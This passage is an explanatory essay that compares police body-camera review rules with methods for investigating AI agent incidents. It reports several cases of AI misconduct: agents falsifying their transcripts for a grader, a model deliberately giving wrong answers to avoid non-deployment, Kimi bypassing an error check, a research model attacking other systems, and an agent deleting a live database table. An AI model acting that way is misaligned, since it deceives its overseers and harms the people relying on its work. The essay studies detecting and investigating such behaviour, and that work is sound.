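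An obvious objection to equal treatment is that an officer who has shot someone is also a possible suspect and an employee. Some states give officers rights for that reason. Connecticut lets an officer who is making a formal statement about force watch the recording with a lawyer or union representative present. But detectives don't normally show suspects all their evidence before first questioning them, so the officer's status as a possible suspect doesn't support pre-review. His status as an employee is a stronger argument, because a department can order its officers to answer, whereas a suspect can refuse to talk. That may justify some extra protection, but a lawyer or limits on how others use the statement would provide it without changing the evidence.

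Equal treatment also matters to people the officer arrests. In a prosecution, the officer is usually a witness for the state, and the prosecutor wants his report to agree with the video. Farber argues that if the officer watches the video first, the defendant never learns what the officer would have remembered without it. This gives the defendant a reason to oppose pre-review even when nobody suspects the officer of wrongdoing.

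### The arguments for watching first

Police Magazine's *Viewing Video* (2015) says that making officers write their reports without the footage is a trap. Officers in gunfights have heard their own shots as quiet pops, remembered firing two or three times when they had fired many more, and seen cartridge cases the size of beer cans fly past. The magazine argues that critics want to catch officers out in honest mistakes like these, and that a report should simply document the facts, whether from memory or video.

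The examples are good evidence that honest officers make large errors. But an officer who has just watched the video is unlikely to mention seeing enormous cartridge cases, and that detail might help a jury understand how distorted his perception was. The worry about credibility is more serious, because an officer can't control how others interpret his mistakes. Force Science News' *Major City Chiefs Association Weighs In on Video Reviews* cites an earlier article that describes the aim as balancing transparency with "honest accountability".

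Arif Alikhan, a former Los Angeles police official who opposed Stoughton in the debate, defends pre-review as a memory aid like those investigators have used for decades. The U.S. Department of Justice lists some of them in explaining his argument: waiting until the officer is calmer, asking open questions about what he saw and heard, and taking him back to the scene. Unlike footage, these methods don't replay the incident. If the officer in the corridor returns to it, the place may remind him of the slamming door, but it won't show him that he fired six shots.

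Supporters of pre-review also say that investigators should use the best evidence. The footage is often the best evidence of what happened, but investigators still have all of it if they question the officer before the officer watches it.

### How people judge a mismatch

Researchers can test whether people mistake honest errors for lies. *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) reports two online experiments with 1,580 people in the United States.

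In the first experiment, 1,372 people read a short report by a fictional officer who said he believed a man had a knife and shot him in the leg. Some learned that the officer had watched his footage before writing, and others that he had written first. The researchers also told some participants that a knife was visible in the footage, which matched the report, and told the rest that none was. No participants saw the footage themselves.

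In the second experiment, 208 people watched six minutes of real footage in which an officer hits a drunk man with a baton. The researchers had altered the officer's report to mention a knife in the man's pocket. The video shows no knife but doesn't rule one out. The researchers told some participants that the report was consistent with the footage and told others that it was inconsistent.

The trust ratings below are worked out from the published averages and differences, on a scale from 1 to 7.

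| | Report described as consistent | Report described as inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: trust in the report | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| First experiment: trust in the footage | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| First experiment: would find the officer guilty | 18% | 46% |
| Second experiment: trust in the report | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment: trust in the footage | 5.6 | 5.7 |

People also rated the report as less accurate when it was inconsistent. The inconsistency made them more willing to charge the officer in the first experiment, but it had no significant effect on charges or guilt in the second. The article reports a 79 percent probability that people in the first experiment's inconsistent group would find the officer guilty, but that figure comes from misreading an odds ratio. The actual share, shown in the table, was 46 percent.

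Anderson and colleagues conclude that officers have reason to fear inconsistencies. That is a fair conclusion about trust, but the verdicts in the first experiment are harder to interpret because the two groups differed in more than whether the report matched the footage. One group read about an officer who shot a man who had a knife, and the other about an officer who shot a man who apparently had none. People may have wanted to punish the officer for the shooting rather than for the discrepancy. If an officer had watched the footage first and written "I thought he had a knife, but the video shows none," his report would have matched it, but the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged him.

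Everyone in the second experiment watched the same events, which avoids part of this problem. That experiment may have found no effect on punishment because people make allowances when they can see how unclear the footage is, because a baton is less serious than a gun, or because 208 people were too few to reveal a moderate effect.

When asked why the officer had reported a knife that wasn't visible, about half the participants in each experiment said the most likely reason was that he thought he saw one. Only around one in five chose lying. That may still worry an officer, since it would mean two or three people on a jury of twelve. But the participants did not deliberate as jurors do, and nobody told them to apply the *Graham* standard.

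Whether the officer wrote or watched first made no detectable difference to trust, perceived accuracy or punishment in the first experiment. Yet when asked about the order directly, participants rated writing first as more reasonable, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.2 for watching first. This is a problem for supporters of early accounts, because participants gave the officer no extra credit for the independent account they said they preferred. On these results, watching first would help an officer's credibility whenever it removed a mismatch. However, the researchers had told participants that the department required the order, and people might be more suspicious of an officer who chose to watch first.

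Anderson and colleagues would rather teach the public and the courts why reports and footage differ than let officers remove the differences. Teaching them would preserve the evidence, but Anderson and colleagues have not yet tested whether it works.

### Which arguments apply to an AI system

*Graham* limits what government officers may do and doesn't apply to a database agent. The garden-tool company could still borrow its main idea and judge the agent by the information it had at the time, not by the orders that failed afterwards. Judging an officer this way requires his own account, but a complete transcript is enough for an agent.

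The reasonable officer is imaginary, but the investigator can give the agent's exact context to several other models and see what they do. If nearly all of them check for open connections before deleting anything, the agent probably fell below a reasonable standard. If they all delete the table, they may share the agent's fault, so she still has to decide what a careful agent should have done. Either way, she can judge the deletion without asking the agent. She needs its account only if she also wants to know why it deleted the table, for instance to predict whether it will do so again.

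The worry about tailored stories does apply to AI systems. Shkolnikov's models leaned further towards a false answer when the manager had no other way to learn the truth, and Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often in a supposedly private note. An agent questioned in its original session already has its own text in context, but it may not know what the company recorded elsewhere, such as in the database log, or whether anyone kept its chain of thought. The investigator can ask for an account without revealing which of these records she has. If the agent replies that it ran a separate check for open connections, and the database log contains no such query, she has found a discrepancy that she might have missed by comparing the account with the transcript alone.

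A mismatch would not tell her that the agent lied. There are several possible causes, and she can test for each of them.

| Why the account and the record differ | What the investigator can do |
|---|---|
| The record is incomplete or someone has altered it | Compare it with a log the agent could not change |
| Compaction removed the relevant text from the context | Restore the text and ask again |
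| The agent confabulated a reason | Change the supposed cause and rerun the agent |
| The agent was trying to mislead her | Look for such a plan in its chain of thought, and ask again with a different stated reader |

None of these tests is conclusive. A model can mislead without writing down a plan to do so, and telling it that someone different will be reading may change an honest answer as well as a dishonest one.

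The strongest police argument for pre-review is that honest officers may lose their careers over a mistake. An AI agent has no career to lose, but its developer can use its answers in training, which creates a similar problem. If the developer lowers the model's reward whenever its account differs from the transcript, the model could increase its reward by becoming more honest. It could also learn to report only what the transcript already contains, much as the students in the virtual bar deleted true details that their cameras had missed. Or it could learn to write down less of its reasoning, so that there is less in the transcript for its account to contradict. In the last two cases, the account and the transcript would agree more often, but investigators would learn less from either.

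That prediction is based on incentives, not on an experiment. But the OpenAI agents that METR investigated had falsified parts of their own transcripts because they expected a grader to read them, so the risk is realistic.

### Training models to confess

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to reward honesty without giving the model a reason to hide anything. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained a model to write a separate confession after its main answer. The confession lists the objectives the answer should have met, analyzes whether it met each one, and then reports any uncertainties or conflicts. A separate model judges the confession, and the reward for the confession depends only on its honesty. A model that cheated on the task and admits it keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

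ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that researchers used GPT-5, which has since been superseded, and added confession training to ordinary training 25 percent of the time.

Barak and colleagues expect training to favour honest confessions because honesty is usually easier than lying well. They imagine a programming task so hard that an honest solution passes the tests only 10 percent of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50 percent of the time. Training on that reward favours the trick. When the model is asked to confess, a lie might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick works, and if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than lying. The argument fails if the model can't recognise what it did wrong, or if lies convince the judge more often than true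 admissions do.

They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence. One was a chef's letter about trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that did not have that many words, and the judge increasingly failed to notice. The same judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent during training. In its confession about the letter, the model correctly reported that it had missed the word counts. Checking an admitted failure is much easier than finding it in a long answer.

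eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* gives figures from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, there was about a 4.4 percent chance that the model would break its instructions and then fail to confess. In some hacking tests it reported nearly 90 percent of its violations. The 4.4 percent seems to be a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have concealed or missed about 22 percent of its violations, so the two figures are less far apart than they look.

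Barak and colleagues later tested an improved version of the training by comparing confessions before and after it. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model already rarely accused itself falsely. When it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to state that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective. In one test, however, the results appeared to get worse. The instructions said that the developer would not deploy the model if it scored above 50 percent, and the model deliberately gave wrong answers. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted the wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had given them to avoid crossing the limit, and the reason is usually what an investigator is missing.

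Confessions were also less reliable when the model was confused than when it had broken the rules on purpose. The newsletter attributes all the observed failures to confusion rather than deliberate concealment. This is reassuring about dishonesty, but it limits how much confessions can help after an accident. Confession training might well get the garden-tool agent to admit that it recognised customers_old as live and deleted it anyway, but if the agent took "old" to mean abandoned, it may not think it has anything to confess.

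When the model confesses, it has its earlier output in its context, along with any chain of thought and the internal state it formed while answering. A confession is therefore closer to pre-review than to an independent account, and the good results are not evidence for withholding the transcript or that the model used privileged access. Barak and colleagues would like to know whether models confess more accurately about their own transcripts than about another model's, but had not tested it. They found that confessions work even when a model writes no chain of thought, which could make them useful as written reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

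In a confession, a model answers the questions in the format and may not volunteer a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In tests, a monitor was often worse at detecting the influence of a hint or bias when given the confession than when given the chain of thought, although the confession helped in some cases.

A developer could also undo the benefit by using confessions to train away the behaviour they reveal. The ML Safety Newsletter explains that such training would select for models that behave well and confess honestly, but also for models that misbehave and hide it. The researchers therefore trained confessions and ordinary abilities on separate examples. Police departments can't as easily separate an officer's account from its consequences, because an officer who admits to using unlawful force can expect to be charged or lose his job.

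### Who answers for the incident

An agent can be answerable in the limited sense that it responds to questions about what it did. It can't compensate the shop's customers, and punishing it would not give anyone a reason to take more care next time unless it changed what people or later versions of the model do. Responsibility for those things lies with people and companies, and there may be several of them:

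- The developer trained the model and answers for general habits such as trusting a table's name, and for whether it warned customers about them.
- The garden-tool company let the agent delete live tables, and decided whether anyone had to approve a deletion and whether to keep backups.
- The engineer asked for more disk space without saying what the agent must leave alone.

The same division exists in policing. Graham sued the city of Charlotte as well as its officers. The trial judge ruled for the city, and Graham did not appeal that part. In *Barnes*, the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether it should count against Felix that he created some of the danger by jumping onto a moving car. A court that looked only at the last two seconds could not have considered that question. Likewise, an investigator who questions the agent only about the moment of the deletion will not examine the company's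 decision to give it that permission.

The agent's fault also doesn't excuse anyone else's. Anthropic eventually attributed the security-test incidents partly to its models' recklessness, but its own test had left the internet connected.

An officer under investigation has a personal interest in his account, but at the garden-tool company, the company itself has the most to gain from a convenient one. It controls the wording of the question, the records the agent receives and the number of attempts. It could ask a hundred times and publish only an answer in which the agent takes all the blame. A model trained to confess might make this easier, because its confession covers how its own answer fell short, not whether somebody should have given it less access. An outside investigator would need every answer the company obtained and the instructions that produced each one.

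## Ways to order the account and the record

An officer can give one account before watching the footage and another afterwards. If the department keeps both, it has evidence of what he perceived as well as his best description of what happened. With an AI system, investigators can use more combinations, because they can copy a run and question each copy separately.

### Two statements from one officer

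Take the officer in the corridor, who remembers firing three times when he fired six. Under the account-first policy, his department would go through four steps:

1. Interview: before he sees any footage, investigators ask what he perceived. He says he heard a gunshot, fired three times and saw nobody behind the man. In less serious cases, a written report can replace the interview.
2. Preservation: the department stores this version so that nobody, including the officer, can edit it.
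3. Review: the officer watches the footage.
4. Supplement: he makes a second statement and marks everything he has added or changed. The first statement stays in the file.

Without the second step, the third can destroy evidence, as it did when the students in the virtual bar deleted true details that their cameras had missed. A supplement should therefore be able to add to or dispute the first statement, but not remove anything from it.

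Under the policy, as the Department of Justice describes it, officers need only note what they changed. It would help if they also noted the source of each change. An officer might add "I now remember a woman behind him" or "the footage shows a woman behind him, but I don't remember her." Only the first is evidence of what the officer saw, and it is weak evidence because, as Vredeveldt and Kesteloo warn, officers can become convinced that they observed something they saw only on video.

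The advocacy group Upturn calls its two-step version of this procedure "clean reporting". It argues that unrestricted access to the footage makes a police report less useful as independent evidence. Farber proposes a similar procedure and would allow supplements only to add details or to explain why the officer's memory differed from the footage. Anyone reading the file could then tell which statements the officer made before watching the video.

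Farber wants this for every incident, partly because footage of an ordinary stop can later decide a legal question, such as whether someone agreed to a search. Suppose an officer remembers a driver saying "sure", but the recording has "I'm not sure". If the officer watched the recording before writing his account, no document would show what he thought he had heard.

### Time, stress and discrepancies

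Farber's rule would take officers more time. An officer who makes four arrests in a shift would write four reports from memory, watch four recordings, and then decide whether each report needs a supplement. A department can avoid most of this work by limiting the procedure to critical incidents, as the Police Executive Research Forum recommends, but it would lose the independent account in cases like the disputed search.

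An officer's stress is a reason to let him rest before the interview, but not to show him the footage first. The risk of waiting is that he may hear about the incident from colleagues or the news. Lewis, a retired homicide detective, suggests letting officers watch the footage immediately after the interview if they want to, because knowing what the camera caught reassures them. Investigators can then ask about any discrepancies straight away or on a later day.

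Officers worry most that lawyers will use those discrepancies against them. Lewis would make the investigator responsible for explaining them in the file. The investigator might explain that sharp vision covers only about 1 to 3 degrees, roughly a thumbnail at arm's length, while many cameras record 120 degrees or more. People notice some things outside that area, so this limit can't excuse every omission, but it does make it unreasonable to assume that an officer saw everything on the recording.

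Lewis also argues that watching first can damage an officer's credibility. If the officer in the corridor watches the video and mentions the woman in his only statement, a reviewer will ask why he fired with her standing behind the man. He can truthfully answer that he never saw her, but his statement suggests that he did. This is a good reply to Smith's worry that two conflicting statements will make an honest officer look like a liar, because a single statement that mixes memory with footage can make him look reckless.

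Neither argument removes the risk. The two-stage procedure puts on record discrepancies that a review-first policy would have hidden, and a jury doesn't have to accept an explanation just because it is in the file.

### Four orders for an AI system

If a leading question spoils an AI system's account, an investigator can restore the system's earlier context and ask again. But she can't forget what she has read herself, and once she knows about the failed orders, her questions may hint at them. She could avoid this by writing her first questions before she reads the end of the transcript, or by having a colleague who hasn't read it write them.

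She has four basic orders to choose from, and she can use more than one.

| Order | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript first | Which explanations fit the whole record | What the agent took to be true before later events | One question, plus the cost of processing the transcript |
| Account first, transcript second | How later evidence changes the account | Whether either version is right | A saved copy of the run and two rounds of questions |
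| Separate instances, different conditions | How much the answer depends on wording, audience or visible text | Which condition gives the true answer | Hundreds of answers, and some way to classify them |
| No self-account | What happened, and which edits change the behaviour | Often the motive | A copy of the environment, many reruns and skilled labour |

When the shop's checkout is down and has to be fixed tonight, it makes sense to show the agent all the records and then ask what went wrong. The agent may identify the right table and command within seconds. Its answer may also include worries it got only from the error messages, so the investigator should treat the answer as a list of leads.

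The second order resembles the police procedure, but copying that procedure exactly would be a mistake. An instance with no transcript can't remember the incident, so its first account is a guess. If it then receives the transcript with that guess still in its context, it may defend the guess in its second account. This is a risk because the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested changed their initial answers less often when they could see them.

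A better version starts from the paused run. A copy of the agent gives its account from the context it had when it deleted the table, and only then sees the checkout errors and the database log. The investigator also needs to ask some copies to reconsider without showing them anything new, because a model may revise its answer just from being asked again. These copies serve as a control, as did the students who watched a nature documentary in the virtual-reality experiment.

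Anthropic used the third order for its security-test incidents, putting different questions to separate copies of a run. A large number of answers can make the results look more precise than they are. With 50 answers, an observed rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, but that margin applies only to one point in one run. Anthropic notes that answers drawn from the same point are highly correlated, so more of them would add little to the precision of its comparisons across the run. To make those comparisons more precise, it is better to ask at more points in the run.

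This order also can't show what a model would do, because its answers may not predict its actions. Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225, it continued anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

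### Doing without the agent's account

The fourth order relies on records and on resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this model forensics and gives an example involving Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Researchers asked the model to add an automatic error check to a code library and then save its work. The library already had many errors, which blocked the save. In 13 percent of runs, Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

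In some of its written reasoning, Kimi complained that the errors would be a lot of work to fix, which suggested laziness. If Kimi was being lazy, it should have used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors, and the researchers found that workarounds did decline smoothly. Alternatively, Kimi may have sincerely thought it should leave the errors alone. In that case, it should sometimes have advised leaving errors alone in somebody else's work, but it never did.

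They then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model trying to hide the workaround should choose the narrow review more often after cheating, but Kimi did not. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of anything worse. They added that the test could have failed for other reasons, such as Kimi suspecting that it was being tested or not understanding what the choice of review meant.

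The Kimi investigation relied on the model's chain of thought for the initial hypothesis that it had cheated out of laziness, but did not rely on asking the model why it had cheated. If models stop writing readable reasoning, investigators who also refuse to question them will need another source of theories.

Resampling can also identify causes that an agent might never mention. Anthropic's internal research model attacked other systems after its target had shut down. When the researchers added an instruction saying it could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The lack of a permitted way to stop was therefore an important cause of the attacks. An investigator who only asked about the model's beliefs could easily have missed this.

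### Preserving the garden-tool run

For the deleted table, the investigator can combine these orders. Before asking the agent anything, she stops the run and copies it. She needs the exact text in the agent's context, including any chain of thought and summaries, along with the model version, its settings and any notes the agent keeps between sessions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the message history and snapshots of the file system as the minimum. She also needs a backup of the database from before the deletion, because a rerun is useless if customers_old no longer exists. If the model's developer stores reasoning that the company can't see, she should ask the developer to keep that text past its normal deletion date.

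She works only with copies of the original session. This protects any unsaved text in the session, and it protects the run from her questions, which can change what a model does. In another case in the same post, Kimi was supposed to improve the instructions for a weaker model that solved mathematics problems, but it often cheated by copying the answers to the practice problems into the instructions. It stopped cheating when the software made it write down after each turn whether it risked doing this. So if a copy of the garden-tool agent answers a question about customers_old and then leaves the table alone, that isn't evidence that the original agent would have left it alone.

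### Questioning the copies

The investigator cuts the run at two points. One set of copies ends after the list of tables, before the agent's remark that customers_old looked like a leftover from a migration. This set shows how the model tends to interpret the list. The other set also includes the remark but ends before the command to delete the table, which shows how the model interprets the list after writing the remark.

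She asks both sets a neutral question, such as "What is each of these tables for, and what will you do next?" She asks further copies the pointed question "Is anything still using customers_old?" Anthropic found that such differences in wording change the answers, so she keeps the results separate. If the copies answer the pointed question by saying that the table has forty open connections, she knows that the agent had the number and could interpret it, but not whether it considered the number before anyone asked.

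Anthropic has used this method of cutting a transcript and inserting a question. The next step comes from laboratory research on self-knowledge. The investigator takes a fresh instance, switches off its saved notes, tells it only that an agent deleted a table called customers_old while freeing disk space, and asks it to guess why. The guess gives her a baseline because the instance made it without any knowledge of the run. It may still reflect the habit that caused the deletion, since a fresh instance has the same weights as the original.

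She then gives the transcript to another fresh instance of the same model and to a different developer's model. Both should see the text only up to the point where she paused the original run, so that later events don't confound the comparison between models. Investigators have given transcripts to other models before, but the idea of testing the agent's explanation against an unrelated model's is inferred from the experiments on privileged access.

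The answers in this table are invented. Each row is a different possible outcome, with the most common answer from each source.

| Copies of the paused run | Fresh instance, no transcript | Same model, with transcript | Different model, with transcript | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The name looked obsolete" | "The name looked obsolete" | "The name looked obsolete" | "The name looked obsolete" | Plausible, but anyone could have guessed it |
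| "It was left over from a migration" | "The name looked obsolete" | "It was left over from a migration" | "It was left over from a migration" | The reason comes from the transcript, where any reader can find it |
| "No other table was big enough" | "The name looked obsolete" | "No other table was big enough" | "It was left over from a migration" | Possibly inside knowledge, possibly a shared mistake |
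| "I saw the connections but took them to be idle" | "The name looked obsolete" | "Nothing showed it was in use" | "Nothing showed it was in use" | The stored transcript may be missing text |

Agreement is least informative in the first row, where all four sources may be giving only the most obvious story about a table with "old" in its name. The third row most needs an experiment, because two instances of one model could share a false belief about themselves. In the last row, the investigator should compare the stored transcript with the exact context of the paused run.

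### Testing the explanations

Suppose she gets the third outcome. She restores the database backup on a machine with no connection to the shop and reruns the agent 100 times from just after the list of tables. It deletes customers_old 80 times. Then she edits the list. These figures are also invented:

| Edit to the list of tables | Deletions in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Table has a neutral name | 76 |
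| Table is no longer the biggest | 74 |
| Neutral name and no longer the biggest | 12 |

If she had tested the name and the size only one at a time, she would have concluded that neither mattered much. Together they account for most of the deletions, because either was nearly enough by itself. The agent's explanation was partly right, but it left out the name. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns about this kind of interaction, and about two other ways in which an edit can mislead:

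- The edit is incomplete. If she renames the table but restarts the run after the remark about a migration, the agent still has its old conclusion in context. She has to restart from before the remark.
- The edit changes something else. Calling the table customers_live removes the word "old" but also adds a warning. A name like customers_b would be a cleaner test.

Adding any text may also have an effect. In Anthropic's reruns of its internal research model, the model backed off in 14 percent of cases when its reasoning began with a neutral statement, up from 5.5 percent without one. Some of that difference may be chance, but it is a good reason to include a harmless edit as a comparison.

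None of these reruns shows whether the agent noticed and understood the forty connections. To test that, she can replace the number with a plain sentence saying that the checkout page is using the table. If the deletions stop, the agent had probably failed to notice or understand the number. If they continue, the agent is willing to delete a table it has been told is in use, and the company should require approval for all its deletions.

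With 50 answers from each set of copies and 100 reruns for each edit, the procedure takes several hundred short runs. That is manageable for an agent that listed some tables and deleted one, but much harder for Anthropic's incidents, where each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic's researchers reran only short stretches, with a Claude model inventing the replies from outside systems. They caution that the invented replies may have made the model behave unusually, and that a rerun that starts late in a run may continue bad behaviour already in its context.

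*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests searching long runs by halves to save effort. The investigator restarts from the middle, sees whether the behaviour still follows, and moves earlier or later depending on the result. About 11 restart points would be enough to find a single decisive step among the roughly 1,880 actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. The search fails if the behaviour built up gradually, as it may have in that case.

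Anthropic and other researchers have used resampling on edited transcripts, so resampling is the most practiced part of the procedure. No one has similarly tested the guessing baseline or the order of the steps in a real incident.

### What outside investigators need

The garden-tool company couldn't do all of this alone. It has the database, the scaffolding and perhaps the transcript, but the developer has the model and its training data. The agent's habit of trusting names may come from training, and questioning the agent or editing its context can't show how the habit arose.

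After the attack on Hugging Face, METR set out what independent investigators would need from AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists its requests:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or access to the environments, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened
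- interviews with staff
- the ability to search training data with automated classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

For deeper investigations, METR would also like ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and study how the model's behaviour changes. This is like editing the list of tables, but it changes the training data and is far more expensive because it requires retraining a model. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or closely review the investigations of the worst ones. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

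METR's own investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. It looked mostly at one week in July and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved after the attack, so the investigators couldn't pause one of its runs to ask it a question, or edit the context to see what changed.

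Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR researchers had received the same access to internal systems as employees for safety reviews. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so people without an agreement can compare its explanation of that incident with their own reading of the record.
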